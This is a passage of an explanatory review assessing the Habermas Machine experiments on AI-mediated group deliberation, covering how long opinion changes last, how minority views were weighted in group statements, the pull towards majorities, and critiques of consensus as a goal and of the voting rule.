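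### Whether the changes last

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments gave their final ratings immediately after the last discussion, at most about an hour after their first ones. Tessler and colleagues report no follow-up, although the assembly's members came back a week later and could easily have answered the previous session's questions again.

There is some evidence that opinions can stay changed after a conversation with an AI. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter in which people spent six minutes talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about US support for Ukraine. The conversation reduced polarization on the issue, and the effect was weaker but still present a month later. But it worked for only some participants and had a modest effect on how people felt about the other side. The model had a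 list of arguments for moderate views and instructions to use them. The Habermas Machine has no such instructions, and its influence may fade faster if people changed their views mainly because the group's text was in front of them.

No independent team appears to have repeated the before-and-after measurements with new participants. The closest later experiments, by Parisi and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, both come from Google DeepMind, and Bakker is one of Li's co-authors.

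## How much weight minority views received

A group can become less divided simply because its dissenters give in, so Tessler and colleagues also measured how much the minority contributed to each group statement. By their measure, minorities influenced the initial statements in proportion to their size and the revised ones somewhat more. People's opinions, however, moved mostly towards the majority.

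### Scoring a text's position

The researchers computed their embeddings with Sentence-T5, a model that turns each text into 768 numbers. These numbers work like coordinates, and texts with similar meanings lie close together.

For each question, the researchers embedded two reference texts, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes" and its opposite. The position axis is the line through these two embeddings. A text's position score is the location of the point on this line closest to the text's own embedding, with the "no" text at 0 and the "yes" text at 1. If *n*, *y* and *x* are the embeddings of the "no" text, the "yes" text and a participant's opinion, the opinion's score is (*x* − *n*) · (*y* − *n*) / |*y* − *n*|².

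The researchers then modelled each group statement's score as a weighted average of the members' scores, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The minority weight is the total weight on members of the smaller side. Members' initial ratings of the position statement determine their side, regardless of what they wrote in their opinions.

Suppose four members of a group favour a tax rise, with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and the fifth opposes it, with a score of 0.2. The majority's average is 0.8. If the minority view has weight *w* and the majority's average has weight 1 − *w*, the group statement scores 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.2*w*, or 0.8 − 0.6*w*. When all five people count equally, *w* is 0.2 and the statement scores 0.68. If a revised statement scores 0.62, *w* is 0.3, so the dissenter has 1.5 times an equal share of influence.

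Many different sets of five weights would fit a single group's score. The researchers therefore estimated the weights across many groups, separately for each kind of split (4–1, 3–2 and so on), and averaged the results.

Minorities made up 29% of group members on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. In the revised statements, the weight rose to 0.36, with a standard error of 0.03. In a group of five, that increase equals about a third of one member's proportional share. The margin of error runs from 0.30 to 0.42, so the weight in the revised statements may have been barely more than proportional.

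Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects in its critiques, and the revision then moves towards the minority. They argue that the revised statements found real common ground, because participants preferred them. But participants chose the revised statement only about two-thirds of the time. If that share was similar in divided groups, and everyone in the minority chose the revision, then only about half of the majority had to choose it as well, so the majority may have tolerated the changes rather than liked them.

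### What the score leaves out

The position scores of participants' opinions correlated at 0.64 with the positions participants had stated, so the scores account for about 41% of the variation in those positions. This correlation is strong enough to show that the scores measure something real, but they are still very noisy.

This noise tends to make a minority's weight look proportional. If the opinion scores were pure noise, the best-fitting weighted average would give all five members equal weight, because an equal average cancels the most noise. A lone dissenter would get a weight of 0.2 and a pair would get 0.4, whatever the group statement said. The real scores are much less noisy, but their noise still biases the weights in the same direction, so the match between 29% and 0.29 is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. The rise to 0.36 is more convincing, because this noise would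 tend to hide it.

Tessler and colleagues also found that 96% of group statements scored within the range of their members' opinions, which they take as a sign of compromise. But a statement that reflected only the majority's view would usually pass this test too. In the tax example, any score from 0.2 to 0.9 would pass.

A more basic limitation is that the score measures a text's stance and not its reasons. Suppose the dissenter opposes the tax rise because it would hurt small shops. A revised statement that calls for a smaller rise would score closer to the dissenter's opinion even if it never mentioned shops. A statement that explained the problem for shops at length and then backed the full rise might score no closer, though many dissenters would prefer it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call the measure imperfect because common ground often comes from new ideas and framings that no average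 of the original opinions would contain.

Human readers could judge whether a statement includes the minority's reasons. Third-party raters judged whether first drafts included the minority view, and their ratings did not differ significantly between machine and human statements. Tessler and colleagues report no such ratings for the revised statements, where the extra minority weight appeared.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes ways to automate part of this check. One is an erasure score, which finds the clause in the statement most similar to each important critique and adds a penalty of 1 minus that similarity, multiplied by the critique's importance. A critique of importance 1 adds 0.1 if its closest clause has a similarity of 0.9, and 0.7 if the similarity is 0.3. Another method regenerates the statement without one person's contribution to see what changes. The proposal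 is untested, and similarity scores may not distinguish a clause that accepts a critique from one that mentions it only to reject it. But regenerating statements would give more direct evidence of a dissenter's influence than a regression can.

### A dissenter who was not persuaded

The study's supplementary materials include a session on compulsory voting in which the winning first statement opposed compulsion. The statement still made concessions to the minority in favour, acknowledging that compulsion might have benefits and suggesting another way to raise turnout. The position score would capture little of these concessions, because it measures only how far the text leans towards "no".

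The remaining dissenter had dropped out by the critique phase, so the revision drew on no critique from that person. If minority views get their extra weight from the critiques, that weight depends on dissenters staying to write them, and those who most dislike the first draft may be the most likely to drop out.

The session was also unusual because the researchers were comparing versions of the system. Each of the four candidate statements came from a different version, and the winning revision came from one without the simulated election. The session is a useful illustration, but it can't show how the full machine usually treats a dissenter.

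### Which way opinions moved

Of the 1,047 rounds in the main cohorts, 803 (77%) began with some disagreement. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Participants' ratings also moved towards the side that had started as the majority. In the first cohort the coefficient was 0.52, or an odds ratio of about 1.7.

Tessler and colleagues conclude that the process "allowed minority positions to flourish", although opinion shifted more often towards the majority. If people changed their minds at random, minorities would grow more often than majorities, because they have more people left to win over. The seemingly small gap between how often majorities and minorities grew therefore probably understates the pull towards the majority.

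In a hypothetical 4–1 group, each person independently has a 10% chance of switching sides. The majority grows only if the dissenter switches and nobody else does, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 7%. The minority grows if the dissenter stays and at least one of the other four switches, which has a probability of 0.9 × (1 − 0.9⁴), or about 31%. (It also grows if the dissenter and at least two others switch, but that adds only half a percentage point.) The table gives the same calculation for a 3–2 group. Its first two rows are an invented illustration, not results from the experiments.

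| | Majority grows | Minority grows |
|---|---|---|
| 4–1 group with random switching | 7% | 31% |
| 3–2 group with random switching | 14% | 22% |
| Observed in the main cohorts | 29–32% | 20–26% |

The observed rate for minorities is about what random switching could produce, so it is poor evidence that their positions did well. The rate for majorities is at least twice as high as in either imaginary group. Some of that difference probably arises because real groups also contain neutral people, who can join the majority without anyone changing sides. Even so, the pull towards the majority seems considerably stronger than comparing 30% with 23% suggests.

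The majority may have had better arguments, so this isn't necessarily a fault. It would be more worrying if people moved because they had read a series of texts that favoured the majority. Tessler and colleagues tested for this as they did for political slant, but used the share of each group's statements that fell on the majority's side of the median opinion. Groups with a larger share did not move significantly further towards the majority (P = 0.37).

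The test makes a large effect of this kind less likely but doesn't rule out a moderate one. The estimate was 0.058 with a standard error of 0.07, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one three times as large as the estimate.

Using the median is also a problem because, in a 4–1 group, the median opinion normally belongs to someone in the majority. In the tax example it is 0.8, so a statement that scores 0.68 counts as being on the minority's side even though it supports the tax rise. The test therefore compares groups whose statements favoured the majority to different degrees, and doesn't show what would have happened with neutral statements.

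Tessler and colleagues infer that any movement towards the majority came from the contents of the statements, not just from seeing the majority's view. A null result can't establish this, because other causes could operate equally in every group. For example, dissenters may give way once they realise they are outnumbered. The opinion exposure cohort is some evidence against that explanation, since people there could also see they were outnumbered, yet their groups did not converge. But a statement written on behalf of the whole group may put more pressure on dissenters than four separate paragraphs, especially if readers think the AI is objective, a concern Cohen and Kugelberg raise in their letter, according to MINT Lab's summary.

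### Minorities in other AI systems

Later tests suggest that language models don't represent minority views well by default. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected opinions from 300 people in the US on each of ten questions and had 18 models summarise them. It scored how well each summary captured individual opinions, and minority opinions scored lower than majority ones for all 18 models.

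Low scores are compatible with proportional treatment, because a summary that gives a 20% minority a fifth of its space may still capture each of those people less well than it captures someone in the majority. The scores also came from a small model that agrees only moderately with human judges. None of the summaries went back to participants for critiques, and in the Habermas Machine experiments minority weight rose after that step. Still, the results were consistent across models, which suggests that a newer model alone would not solve the problem.

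Members of a minority may also not feel heard even when their view gets into the text. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which junior members of a group could send private messages to an AI. The AI paraphrased the messages and posted them publicly, mixed with its own counterarguments so that nobody could tell whose they were. The juniors wrote more, but they felt less safe, less influential and less satisfied. In interviews, the researchers learned that senior members often discounted the AI's posts, and that juniors felt less ownership of points in the AI's wording.

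Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments usually felt that they had influenced the outcome. Because everyone's opinion goes through the machine, an AI-written text may not mark anyone out as a dissenter. The groups also had no bosses. In a workplace or party committee, which would have them, people might find the machine's concessions to a minority easier to ignore than a colleague's objection.

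### Is agreement the right goal?

Palomo Hernández objects that the Habermas Machine makes agreement a necessary outcome, so a group can't conclude that its members' positions are irreconcilable. He points out that Habermas called consensus unattainable. On this reading, Habermas wanted people to argue with a willingness to agree and to keep any conclusion they reached open to challenge. He also argues that dissenters can't contest the others' arguments directly because input is private, so any change of view comes from a text that an algorithm predicted they would accept.

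Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions rather than a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of "settled disagreement". Tessler, Evans and colleagues add that common ground can mean agreeing on what is in dispute, which gives a later vote or negotiation a clear agenda.

This is a good answer to the claim that the machine *must* produce agreement, since about 61% of groups in the first main cohort were still not unanimous at the end and nothing in the procedure broke down. It is less convincing as a description of the experiments, because the endorsement question asked participants whether they personally agreed with the statement, not whether it was a fair record. Tessler, Evans and colleagues also describe the statements as "We believe" texts about shared values, and present mapping disagreements as another form of common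 ground. The machine could probably write such a map, but the experiments give little idea of how people would respond to one.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects more narrowly that participants' rankings show whether a statement is acceptable, but not whether people have taken in one another's perspectives. It suggests an evaluation modelled on the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which checks whether people who share underlying concerns also prefer the same policies, and whether people with different concerns prefer different ones. A group can score well while its members still disagree. Such a test would help distinguish dissenters who were persuaded from those who merely went along.

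### Equal votes and unequal stakes

The Habermas Machine gives every participant an equal vote, even if the outcome matters far more to some of them than to others. The question about lowering the voting age to 16 is an extreme example, because all the participants were adults and so the people with the most at stake had no vote.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that designers could change the machine's voting rule to amplify minorities. This would only partly solve the problem, because the smaller side is not always the one with more to lose. If four tenants and one landlord discussed rent control, a rule that favours minorities would help the landlord, even if the tenants had more to lose. Weighting people by their stakes would require someone to decide what those stakes are, and participants would have a reason to exaggerate them.

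The Schulze method, the present voting rule, does not guarantee minorities any influence. If three of a group's five members rank the same statement first, it wins even if the other two rank it last. Their protection depends on which candidate statements are available and on whether the majority ranks a compromise highly. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) notes that minority influence in the *Science* study was an empirical result that held only on average, and raises the question of what a voting rule could guarantee a coalition of, say, 30% of participants. Minority views could have had an average weight of 0.36 even if they had almost no influence in some groups.

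*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* tries a different goal, using opinions from the Habermas Machine dataset. A language model calculates how improbable a statement would be as an expression of each member's opinion, and the worst result becomes the statement's score. A statement that ignores one member's opinion therefore scores badly even if it satisfies the other four. But a single member with extreme views can then pull the statement away from what everyone else wants. Palomo Hernández notes that the designers of the 2022 forerunner expected similar results from maximising the most dissenting member's agreement and from maximising the average, so the choice may matter less in practice than in theory.

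Giving dissenters more influence also gives people more reason to pretend to dissent. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the machine relies on people stating their opinions sincerely. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), Gudiño-Rosero used data from a 2023 UK deliberation experiment to study how strategically written input can amplify or suppress viewpoints in AI-written consensus statements, and how this effect varies with the balance of opinion.
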